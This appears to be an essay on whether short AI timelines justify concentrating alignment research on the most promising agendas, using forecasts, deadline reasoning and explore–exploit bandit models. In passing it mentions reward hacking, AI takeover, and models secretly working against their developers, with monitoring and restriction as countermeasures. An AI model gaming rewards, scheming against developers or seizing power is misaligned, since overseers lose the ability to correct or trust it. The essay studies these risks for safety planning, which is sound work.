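# Do short AI timelines justify concentrating effort on the most promising alignment agendas?

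## The argument for concentrating and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry behind it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, before the field existed, that people should make sure the purpose they put into a machine is one they really want. Present-day systems already go wrong in small ways, such as reward hacking, which means finding tricks that earn a high score in training without doing the task. Many alignment researchers are preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. A superintelligent system with the wrong aims might gather power to pursue them, and people might then be unable to correct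 it.

Researchers, money and computing power are limited, and how to divide them among approaches to alignment seems to depend on how soon powerful AI will arrive. If it is decades away, the field has time to try many ideas and see which ones work. If it is only a few years away, it seems that people should stop exploring and put their effort into whatever looks best now. This argument is plausible, but it combines several claims, some of which could be false while the others are true.

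### Alignment agendas and why there are several

An alignment agenda is a sustained research programme with its own account of how to make AI systems act as intended. Five of the main kinds are:

- Learning from feedback: developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, or on judgements that another AI makes by applying written principles, as in the method called Constitutional AI.
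- Scalable oversight: AI systems help people to supervise AI systems that are too capable for people to check alone. In debate, one version of this, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do.
- Interpretability: researchers study the internal workings of a trained model to find out what it is computing.
- Agent foundations: theorists try to work out, mostly in mathematics, what it is for something to be an agent or to have a goal.
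- Non-agentic designs, such as Scientist AI: developers would build a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

Finer divisions give far more than five. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists 24 agendas that bear on just one problem, the difficulty of specifying human values. The boundaries between agendas are also loose. Interpretability covers both the attempt to reverse-engineer a whole model and what the *Shallow Review* calls pragmatic interpretability, where researchers use lightweight tools to build monitors they can apply soon. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, said on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the large AI companies all follow some mixture of training a good character into the model, scalable oversight and close monitoring. That mixture could be counted as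 one agenda, which would mean the companies have already concentrated, or as three, which would mean they have diversified. Any claim about "the best agenda" therefore depends partly on how the speaker divides the field.

The field has not settled on one approach partly because researchers want somewhat different things. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that no single ideal unites them, since work that advances one can set back another. The paper also treats the disagreement as partly factual, on the grounds that hardly anyone wants an AI takeover, so researchers who put other aims first must find a takeover implausible.

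The other reason is that the approaches tried so far have known gaps. Irving gives an example from feedback training. Around 2022 his team at DeepMind had a model, Sparrow, that mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. The team then trained it on some poetry. It still answered factual questions acceptably, but it also readily wrote racist poems. The good behaviour had not carried over to the new kind of task, and Irving worries that the step from human-level to superhuman AI will be a much bigger change of that sort.

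Debate has a different gap, which showed up when Beth Barnes ran experiments at OpenAI with human debaters arguing about physics problems. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the flaw. The honest debater could only say there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the judge had no good reason to believe it. Irving says there is still no good solution.

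Researchers sometimes call a field in this condition pre-paradigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. It means that people in the field do not yet share a set of problems, methods and standards of success. In alignment, even the list of problems is open to dispute. The *Shallow Review* calls its own list "noncanonical" and ties it to one view of the field.

### Exploring, exploiting and the last night of the holiday

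In this debate, a timeline is a probability distribution over when AI of a stated capability will arrive. A "short" timeline puts much of the probability within a few years. The deadline is the date after which further research can no longer affect the AI systems that matter. It can fall well before the AI arrives, because every agenda has a lead time, which is the time between choosing the agenda and being able to use its results.

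Exploration means spending effort on a less-tested agenda partly to learn how good it is, and exploitation means spending it on the agenda that looks best on present evidence. Suppose a family on holiday has seven nights in a small town and eats well at one restaurant on the first night. On the second night they might risk a worse dinner by trying somewhere else, because if the new place is better, they have five more nights to enjoy it. On the seventh night the same discovery would come too late to use, so they go back to their favourite.

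The example captures the logic well, but it makes the case for concentrating look stronger than it is in two ways. First, the last night removes only the value of learning about the untried restaurant, so the family should still go there if they have good reason to think dinner would be better. Second, the family has eaten at its favourite, whereas nobody has aligned a superintelligence by any method. As Irving points out, all the evidence that AI companies have comes from systems that are not superintelligent. The evidence for a favourite alignment agenda is therefore indirect.

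### The premises

Concentration means giving most of the available effort to one agenda or a very few. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. Trying a less-tested agenda pays off mainly later, when people use what they have learned.
2. The deadline is near, so there is not much "later".
3. One agenda is recognisably the best on present evidence.
4. Effort that moves to that agenda is productive there, and does more good than it did where it was.
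5. Therefore most alignment effort should go to that agenda.

Someone dividing a real budget would probably start with premise 2, because everything else depends on how much time is left. Forecasters disagree by decades, and the first job is to turn that spread into a deadline that a decision can use. Premise 1 then becomes a question about quantities: how much is one more trial worth with two years left, or with five? (Mathematicians study choices of this kind as "bandit problems".)

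Premise 4 applies when choosing between one line of work and several at once. A tenth team may add much less to an agenda than the second team did. An agenda may also require serial time, meaning calendar time that more people cannot shorten because each step needs the result of the one before. Premise 3 depends on whether anyone can tell in advance which agenda is best, and the obvious evidence to check is the record of such judgements in other fields.

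Three other considerations could strengthen or weaken the argument even if its premises are roughly right. The first is correlated failure, the tendency of two agendas to fail under the same conditions. If the alternatives would fail whenever the leading agenda does, they offer little protection, and the case for concentrating is stronger. The second is option value, the value of being able to change course after learning more, which is a reason to keep some people and money in reserve. The third is that AI systems may end up doing much of the later research. If so, a lot of work might still get done in a short time, and the short timeline in premise 2 would be less of a constraint than it seems.

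Finally, the "effort" in the conclusion is the work of many people. What a single laboratory or funder should do depends on what the others are already doing, so a funder could have good reason to back a neglected agenda even if the field as a whole should lean towards the most promising one.

### Who reasons this way

In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, wrote that timelines could bear on whether a person should be "exploiting", by seeking influence over AI in the near term, or "exploring", by building up skills for later. He was talking about careers, but in the next sentence he added that timelines could also affect which alignment directions are useful. He should not be counted as a supporter of the argument, because his thesis was that people need to take mostly the same actions across any reasonable range of timelines, and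 that only extreme differences (he contrasts one year with a hundred) change much.

One commenter, a researcher, disagreed and came closer than Brundage had to the argument for concentrating. With a deadline of five years, the commenter would probably work on scaling up the most promising existing approaches, "warts and all"; with ten, on conceptual progress that others could scale up later; and with twenty, on mentoring and building the field. The commenter guessed that between a quarter and a half of AI safety researchers would also find better timelines useful in choosing technical problems. Brundage seems to have accepted some of this, because he said in the comments that if he rewrote the post he would mention some of the points about alignment agendas as counterexamples.

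A similar exchange took place a few weeks later in the comments on *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth). Wentworth argued that timelines matter to the choice of research only when they are very short, around the 18 months he allowed for putting the best current idea into use. A commenter, sudo, replied that this delay was itself something to work on. Sudo wrote that paying engineers to build the best current alignment idea into production models might be a waste if timelines are long but very important if they are short.

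Sudo's example applies premises 1 and 2, but the engineers in it are shortening a lead time so that an existing idea is ready when someone needs it. That work is worthwhile even if one has no view about which *new* agendas deserve money. Another commenter, jacob_cannell, went further. He argued that if AGI is less than ten years away, nearly all of the exploratory theory that will matter to it already exists, much as the basic principles of aerodynamics were decades old when the Wright brothers began experimenting. If AGI is less than five years away, he thought the best strategy might be to retrain quickly as a research engineer.

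The fullest attempt to plan for a short timeline is *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Hobbhahn considered it plausible that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company. He asked what he would propose if such a company offered to carry out any safety plan that delayed it by no more than three months. His answer assumes no major scientific breakthroughs and somewhat better versions of existing tools. He gave lower priority to basic research on interpretability and scalable oversight because, he wrote, working out the fundamentals first is "too risky of a bet" in a short-timeline world.

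The plan resembles exploitation in these respects, but it spreads effort across many measures. Its first layer includes keeping models' written reasoning readable, monitoring that reasoning and the models' actions, restricting models on the assumption that they may be secretly working against their developers, studying when models do so, testing, and security. Hobbhahn described this as throwing the kitchen sink at the problem. He also wanted basic research to continue at lower priority, and he thought a better plan would choose measures with strong evidence that they do not fail together.

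### Two conclusions that are easy to confuse

Hobbhahn's plan shows why "concentrate on the best bets" needs to be split into two conclusions. The weak one is that funders should shift some effort towards the leading agenda. To support it, it is enough that the next team would now do more good on that agenda than elsewhere. The strong one is that funders should fund only the leading agenda, which requires the same to remain true for every team that moves, including the last one working on anything else.

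Premises 1 and 2 also don't fully support the strong conclusion. A funder can back a second agenda to learn about it, or because it might work where the first fails. A near deadline weakens the first reason but doesn't affect the second, as long as that agenda can deliver in time.

None of the writers above defends the strong conclusion. The commenter under Brundage's post would scale up plural "approaches", and sudo was proposing to fund one group of engineers, not to close down everyone else. These sources are fair evidence that people treat short timelines as a reason to favour work that is ready or nearly ready, but not that anyone has shown it would be wise to drop the rest.

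Some people with equally short timelines draw the opposite conclusion. Irving now leads research at Resolution, a nonprofit that he and colleagues launched in 2026. Reed (2026), who interviewed him, reports that he thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Resolution's founders nevertheless plan to pursue many lines of theory and experiment in parallel, all of which, they say, could fail. They complain that safety research inside the AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches. They dispute premise 3 of the argument for concentrating, since they know of no single approach of the kind they are seeking that is highly likely to succeed.

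## Turning uncertain timelines into a deadline

Irving forecasts that superintelligence might arrive in two to three years. Someone choosing an alignment agenda needs a different date, the deadline for useful research. Two people who accept the same forecast can set that deadline years apart because they disagree about which event will make further research too late to help.

### Which event is the deadline

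The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists several events that people have in mind when they talk about timelines. They include the arrival of a system with some stated ability, the moment when AI has taken over AI research and humans are out of the loop, and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change how things turn out. For alignment research, three dates seem worth considering:

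- The date when AI systems take over AI research. They might then build better systems so quickly that human researchers have little time to test anything. (AI systems could still do useful alignment research after that, so it isn't strictly the end.)
- The date when a system could overpower humanity. If that system has the wrong aims, no later discovery will help, so this is the latest deadline that makes sense.
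- The date when developers fix the training methods for either of those systems. A better way to train a model has to be ready before the training run starts, or it must wait for the next run.

Estimates of when training methods will be frozen can easily be too late. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, the AI company Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026 and had released none of them by early November. Anyone who judges the state of AI from public releases is therefore some months behind.

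Suppose that automated AI research begins in December 2027, that a system able to overpower humanity follows in December 2029, and that building a finished idea into a training run takes six months. A new training method would have to be ready by June 2027 to affect the automated researcher, or by June 2029 to affect the more dangerous system. If building it in takes the 18 months that Wentworth allowed, the first deadline moves to June 2026, so the same forecast can give deadlines three years apart.

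The right deadline depends partly on the agenda. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, separates measures that shape a model during training from measures that surround the finished model, such as monitoring and access control. A better monitor could still be useful months after it was too late to use a better training method.

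For training methods, the first automated AI researcher is probably the system to plan around, because if it has the wrong aims, everything it helps to build may have them too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, warn that a company that used a misaligned system of this kind to improve AI further would put people in an extremely bad position. Planning around this system is cautious, but it also makes the deadline early, and an early deadline is a good part of the case for concentrating effort.

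### What forecasters expect

Lifland and his co-authors work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and their timelines are among the shortest of any detailed forecasts. They define a Superhuman AI Researcher as, roughly, a system so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a more demanding milestone, beats the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

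A survey of AI researchers conducted in 2023 is at the other end, and its responses predate most of the progress that worries the AI Futures Project. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, discusses this survey and Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | When |
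|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus, in Sarma and colleagues | AI that meets set criteria, some of which involve robotics | About five years from 2025 |
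| 2023 survey, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| 2023 survey, in Sarma and colleagues | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

Some of the spread in timelines comes from definitions. The same respondents put full automation of labour 69 years later than machines that outperform humans at every task, although the two sound similar. Sarma and colleagues note that even within one definition, the wording of the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. But definitions don't explain all of the spread, since people in the same organisation who look at the same data also reach very different conclusions.

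The November forecasts are also very new. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. At that point Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the three, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. The biggest reason for the change between August and November was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing at roughly twice its earlier pace (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

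The update warrants caution for two reasons. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. The AI Futures Project's own model had also failed badly. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one the group inferred from METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues have suggested possible explanations for the error but have not reached a firm conclusion. Their new methods give central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but that range understates the uncertainty if the methods share a mistake.

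Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks they do share one. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply. At an 80% success rate, he writes, the length of task AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts projected. This is useful evidence, but he uses little if any data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so both could be right about the companies they looked at.

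2027 is not the consensus even among people who worry about AI takeover. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most of them still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months.

A short deadline deserves a substantial probability, but a probability close to 100% would be hard to defend. The estimate should also allow for a deliberate slowdown, because Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody slows AI down by much when they forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Such a slowdown is possible. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call for one by Anthropic's chief executive, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. As an illustration, suppose someone puts the chance of a short deadline at 60% without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 25% chance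 of a slowdown big enough to prevent one. They should plan on a 45% chance of a short deadline.

### Why the median is the wrong date to plan on

When a planner reduces a forecast to one date, the deadline depends on which date they choose. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and many readers seem to have taken this as the date the authors expected. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians (the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not) were somewhat later. A planner who used the most likely year would therefore have prepared for an earlier arrival than one who used the median.

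Using the median doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't show how much probability lies on each side of the date at which the best decision changes. Suppose a funder can move some effort from the leading alignment agenda to an untested one. If the deadline comes before the new work is ready, the move lowers the chance of avoiding an AI takeover by 3 percentage points. If the deadline comes later, the move raises that chance by 4 points. These numbers are invented for illustration.

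Let p be the probability that the deadline is short. Exploring then gains 4 × (1 − p) on average and loses 3 × p. Concentrating wins only if

3p > 4(1 − p), which means p > 4/7, or about 57%.

A planner whose median falls just inside the short period might have p = 52%. Going by the median, they would concentrate, but exploring is still better by 0.36 points on average, because concentrating loses more when timelines turn out to be long than exploring does when they turn out to be short.

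The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose effort counts double in the short case, for instance because fewer other people are preparing for it. The loss from exploring is then 6 points, and concentrating is better whenever p is above 40%. Two forecasters could both have a median of 2031 while one puts 45% on a short deadline and the other 10%. The first should concentrate and the second should explore, so the median alone isn't enough to choose between the strategies.

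Median forecasts also change faster than research programmes can, so a laboratory that reorganised its research around each new median would get very little done. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure they later revised to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is good enough at programming that an AI company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using it. By November, the group thought that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

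Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios, and preparing for those that are plausible and serious even if they aren't the most likely. Mowshowitz, who is far more alarmed, makes much the same point. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

### Weighting each scenario by what effort can achieve there

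The doubling in the example is a crude version of what the research organisation Forethought calls leverage. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, an explicitly rough note it published in January 2026, defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline turns out to be true. Leverage is separate from the probability of that timeline, and both matter to a decision.

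It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research:

- By the end of 2027, one of the current leading companies in the United States very likely gets there first. The world looks much as it does today, and the safety community has money it cannot spend well in time.
- By the end of 2035, the leader is probably still American but may be a different company, and governments have had years to get used to AI.
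- By the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower, so people may have longer to make use of human-level AI systems.

The usual case for focusing on short timelines is that they are more neglected and carry a higher risk of takeover, which leaves more risk to remove. Forethought accepts both points, but more time also lets people accumulate money, researchers and understanding. Forethought cites historical growth of 10–25% a year for the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work. Over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, that rate would increase the community's resources two- to sixfold.

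The note's new consideration is how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a small group then seizes power anyway. Two estimators, called Mia and Will in the note, each multiplied their probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation. Mia got 0.21 for the short timeline (2027) and 0.27 for the medium one (2035), while Will got 0.044 and 0.068. Mia's estimates are four to five times as high as Will's, mainly because Will is much more pessimistic about values. But they roughly agree that the future would be about 30–50% more valuable on the medium timeline than on the short one.

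The short timeline does worse mainly because a rapid takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize control, and the long one mainly because authoritarian governments, particularly China's, are likely to have more influence. On the published totals, the medium timeline beats the long one by about 60–90%. However, Mia's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the note's 0.14, and correcting this would lower her figure from 93% to about 75%. Forethought doesn't put much weight on any of this, and says the same people could easily rank the timelines differently on another day.

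Forethought's advice depends on what someone can contribute. It thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately should focus on short timelines, because they can probably remove enough extra risk there to outweigh the lower value of the future in those scenarios. Funders should lean towards 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively until there are new organisations and researchers to use them. People who aim to improve the future *given* that no takeover happens should tentatively look further ahead, to around 2045.

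These weights fit easily into the worked example. If a point of success in the short case is worth w times as much as a point in the later case, concentrating wins when

p > 4 / (4 + 3w).

Take a funder who can reduce takeover risk equally well in both cases. The later future is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much, so w is between 0.67 and 0.77, and the threshold rises to 63–67%. A researcher who can reduce risk twice as much in the short case has a w between 1.33 and 1.54, and a threshold of 46–50%. If both put the chance of a short deadline at 55%, the researcher should concentrate and the funder should explore, even though they agree about the forecast. (This keeps the invented 3 and 4 points for both of them, which is unrealistic.)

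The analysis compares dates, not alignment agendas. High leverage on short timelines is a reason to do work that produces results soon, and several agendas might do that. The inputs have also changed since Forethought published the note, when the end of 2027 was nearly two years away. By the time of the November forecasts, it was about 13 months away. The short scenario had become more probable, but anyone who would first have to train or hire people had lost much of their leverage over it.

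### Being ready at any time

Shah and colleagues build uncertainty about timelines into their planning. In April 2025, they wrote that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, defining it as a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They also stressed that such forecasts are unreliable, citing an analysis of 95 predictions about AI from before 2015. It found that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

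The paper concludes that an AI developer needs an "anytime" approach, a set of safety measures it could put into use quickly whenever it had to. The paper therefore concentrates on measures that fit into current methods of building AI. It leaves out foundational research that could take many years to produce results, though it acknowledges that such research might bring greater safety benefits.

This supports giving priority to what already works until a usable set of measures exists. Once the measures are in place, exploring becomes less risky. In the worked example, exploring lost 3 points in the short case because it took effort away from work that would have been ready. If good measures are already available, the loss might be only 1 point, and concentrating would then be better only if the probability of a short deadline were above 80%. The loss shrinks this much only if developers have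 the measures working. A list of techniques that a company could in principle adopt would reduce it far less.

### Whether the date matters to the choice of research

Wentworth would say that most of this effort over dates is unnecessary. He meant his 18 months as an upper bound, since a competent team that needs longer for a complicated software project has usually run into an unsolved research problem. He thought the true figure was probably under six months. In his view, if takeoff is more than 18 months away, researchers should be improving their understanding and looking for better ideas, and it makes little difference whether AGI is 10 years away or 100. He made an exception for recruiting and mentoring, where he thought dates mattered up to about five years out.

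This seems mostly right for long timelines. But Wentworth makes an exception if there is any nontrivial probability of takeoff within those 18 months, and in 2022 he could add that most forecasters were very confident it would not come so soon. Eighteen months from November 2026 is May 2028. Even if we halve the AI Futures Project's probability of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, it is still somewhere between a sixth and a third. By Wentworth's own test, timelines now affect which alignment research to choose.

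Sudo replied that some ideas are only worth developing on certain timelines, such as work on defining agency, which could be very valuable but would take a long time. Wentworth called this a crux. He expects most important foundational progress to come from solving problems that many approaches share, which would also help nearer-term work. His own research on abstraction, for instance, grew out of agent foundations but might also help interpretability. If he is right, exploration loses less under short timelines than the worked example assumes. But the benefit to interpretability is only a possibility, and one example from his own research is weak evidence.

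Daniel Paleka objected that the date is a clue to what dangerous AI will look like. AI that comes soon will probably resemble current models, but AI that comes much later may not, and interpretability tools for transformers, the design behind today's language models, might then fail completely. Wentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal but thought people should investigate it directly, since the date depends on which design succeeds first, not the reverse. Adam Jermyn answered that the date can also affect the design. If humanity lost the ability to make computer chips, for example, the delay would give researchers time to discover quite different designs.

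For someone choosing an agenda, Paleka's point holds whichever way the causation runs, because a clue can be useful without being a cause. Short timelines favour agendas that study present-day models. This reason to concentrate effort is separate from the falling value of exploration, and it doesn't single out one agenda, because feedback training, scalable oversight, monitoring and much of interpretability all study such models.

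### If nothing can work soon

A different argument is that researchers should work as if AI were far off, even if it may be near. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term*, a short forum post, considers a researcher who believes that AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon and that no available approach can reduce the danger in time. Under these assumptions near-term work is useless, so the researcher does better to build the field or do foundational work. The catastrophe will probably come before they finish, but they can only make a difference in the unlikely case that there is more time.

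The reasoning is valid and follows from the formula for leverage. As w falls towards zero, the threshold rises towards 100%, so no probability of a short deadline is high enough to justify concentrating on it. But the more confident someone is that the deadline is short, the smaller w has to be for exploring to be better. At p = 90%, a point of success in the short case must be worth less than about 15% of a point in the later case, while at p = 60% it can be worth up to about 89%. To favour longer-term work, someone who is nearly certain of a short deadline therefore needs to be nearly certain that nothing will help by then.

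Near-certainty that nothing will help seems hard to justify. The post does not take this view, and suggests that some approaches may plausibly be ready in the near term. One reply adds that hardly anyone has worked on many of the near-term approaches, so they have not been shown to fail. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence *likely* to go well if someone built it in 2027. That claim is much weaker than the argument requires, because work that raised the chance of success from 10% to 15% would be well worth doing even though failure would still be likely.

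Plans should weight each possible future by its probability multiplied by how much alignment work would change the outcome. Planning around the futures in which humanity survives, on the grounds that most of them probably involve people buying more time, gives the wrong weights. Some of those futures turn out well whatever alignment researchers do, while their work could make the difference in some futures that would otherwise end badly. For a researcher with something useful to offer by next year, much of the weight may still fall on the short deadline.

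## What trying another agenda is worth before the deadline

In the simplest model of the choice between agendas, testing a less-tried one pays off mainly later, so a near deadline leaves too little time to benefit from the test. This is the argument for concentrating effort. It no longer holds after one change to the model, and the changed version is probably closer to alignment research.

### A trial that has to pay for itself

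Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler has a fixed number of plays on several slot machines and doesn't know how much each machine pays on average. The gambler learns something about an unfamiliar machine by playing it, but uses up a play that could have gone to the best machine found so far.

Suppose a planner has two options. The favourite yields 0.6 in every period. The new option has a 0.3 chance of yielding 1 in every period, and otherwise it always yields 0. One trial reveals which. (The numbers in these examples are illustrations, not estimates.) The new option yields 0.3 per period on average, half as much as the favourite, so with one period left the planner should choose the favourite.

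With N periods left, a planner who tries the new option first gets 0.3 on average in the first period. They then keep the new option if it is good and go back to the favourite if it isn't, so each later period is worth

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72.

The total is 0.3 + 0.72(N − 1), or 0.72N − 0.42. Staying with the favourite throughout gives 0.6N.

| Periods left | Try the new option first | Stay with the favourite |
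|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.74 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.46 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 6.78 | 6.00 |

The trial loses 0.3 once and gains 0.12 in each later period. It needs three later periods to make up the loss, so it is worthwhile only when N is at least 4. This is the sound part of the argument for concentrating. The loss comes at once but the gains build up over time, so a short horizon cuts them off.

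How short the horizon has to be depends on both options. If the favourite pays s and the new option has a chance q of paying 1, with q below s, the trial is worthwhile when

N > 1 + (s − q) / (q(1 − s)).

A long shot with a 0.1 chance of success is worth trying only if N is at least 14 when the favourite yields 0.6, but N need only be at least 3 when the favourite yields 0.2. So a near deadline is a much stronger reason to stop exploring if the favourite is already good. Two people with the same timelines could therefore disagree about exploring because only one of them thinks current alignment methods mostly work.

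Mathematicians have proved a more general version of this. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes an index for an uncertain option, which is roughly the highest sure payment per round that a rational player would give up in order to try it. The index depends on what the player believes about the option and on how many rounds are left. In the example above it works out at 0.3N / (0.7 + 0.3N):

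| Rounds left | Index of the new option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

The planner should try the new option whenever its index is above the favourite's 0.6, which is again true when N is 4 or more. On the last round the index falls to the plain average of 0.3, because the planner has no later rounds in which to use what they learn.

Bradt and colleagues proved in 1956 that following the index is optimal when one option is uncertain and the other is known. With several uncertain options and a fixed number of rounds, it may not be optimal. Lattimore, citing a 1985 book by Berry and Fristedt, says the index is optimal in general only if future rewards lose value at a constant rate. It still does well as a rule of thumb, and Lattimore proves that its losses grow about as slowly as those of the best-known alternatives.

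The index also changes much faster near the deadline than earlier. For payoffs with bell-shaped noise, Lattimore's upper limit on the bonus for an uncertain option is about 1.45 standard deviations of the player's uncertainty with 10 rounds left, 2.15 with 100 and 2.83 with 1,000. This fits Wentworth's view that whether AGI is 10 or 100 years away makes little difference to research. If the bandit model is right, timeline forecasts matter mostly when the deadline is close.

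People seem to behave roughly as the model recommends. In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) had people choose between two slot machines on a screen. Each play paid between 1 and 100 points, and one machine always paid more on average. The experimenters dictated the first four plays to control what each person knew. In some games, people had to play one machine once and the other three times, which left them less sure about the machine they had played once. They then had either one free choice or six.

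On the first free choice, people chose the less familiar machine more often when they had six choices ahead than when they had one. With six choices, they picked it about half the time even when it had averaged 8 points less than the other. Of the 30 people in the analysis, 25 valued information more in the longer game. People also chose more randomly in the longer game, and they seem to have valued information somewhat more than an optimal player would. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effects of a longer game.

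This is good evidence that people explore less when time is short, but not that they would be right to do so in alignment research, because every play in the experiment counted towards the score.

### When only the end result counts

Suppose instead that only what the planner has at the deadline counts. A poor result during the trial then does not in itself lower the payoff. If the trial leaves enough time to finish either option, trying the new one first is worth 0.72 and staying with the favourite is worth 0.6, however few periods there are.

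The planner now needs to know whether the work fits before the deadline. Suppose the planner can work on only one thing at a time and the trial takes 6 months. After that, the favourite needs 12 months of development before anyone can use it, and the new option needs 18.

| Time to the deadline | Try the new option first | Stay with the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 months | 0 | 0 |
| 12 to 18 months | 0 | 0.60 |
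| 18 to 24 months | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 24 months or more | 0.72 | 0.60 |

If the deadline is 12 to 18 months away, the trial does serious harm because it leaves the planner too little time to finish the favourite. Between 18 and 24 months, it is harmless but pointless, since good news about the new option would come too late to act on. From 24 months on, it is worth the full 0.12, however distant the deadline.

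A short horizon is therefore a problem only if it is too short to fit both the trial and the lead time. In the previous section's example, a training method had to be ready by June 2027 to affect the first automated AI researcher, or by June 2029 to affect a system able to overpower humanity. A three-month trial starting in November 2026, followed by a year of development, would finish in February 2028. That is eight months too late for the automated researcher but 16 months early for the other system.

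Shorter lead times also help people who want to explore. If engineers could cut the new option's development from 18 months to 12, the trial would be worth running with as little as 18 months left, rather than 24. The engineers sudo wanted to fund might build tools that speed up the adoption of other ideas too.

The table treats the favourite as either finished or unfinished, which is too generous to exploring. In practice, six more months would probably have made the favourite better. If the delay lowers its payoff by d, trying the new option first yields

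0.3 + 0.7 × (0.6 − d),

and this beats 0.6 only if d is below about 0.17. The trial would still be worthwhile if the delay cut the favourite's payoff from 0.6 to 0.5, but not if it cut it to 0.4. The loss is likely to be larger when time is short, because six months is half of a one-year programme and only a tenth of a five-year one. A near deadline can therefore still favour concentrating, but through the work that a trial displaces.

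Bandit theorists call the search for the best final choice "pure exploration" or "best-arm identification". *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) shows that this search needs a different strategy from maximizing the total reward collected along the way. The paper measures performance by regret, the shortfall from what the best option would have given. Its main theorem is that the better a strategy's guarantee on regret during the search, the worse its guarantee on regret for the final choice. A player who loses little during the search has rarely tried the options that looked poor, and may have misjudged one of them.

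The difference can be large. To earn a high total over a long game, a player should try the inferior options a number of times that grows only logarithmically with the number of plays, so going from 1,000 plays to 10,000 calls for only about a third more plays on them. To make the best final choice, the player should keep giving every option a fixed share of the plays, so ten times as many plays means ten times as many on each.

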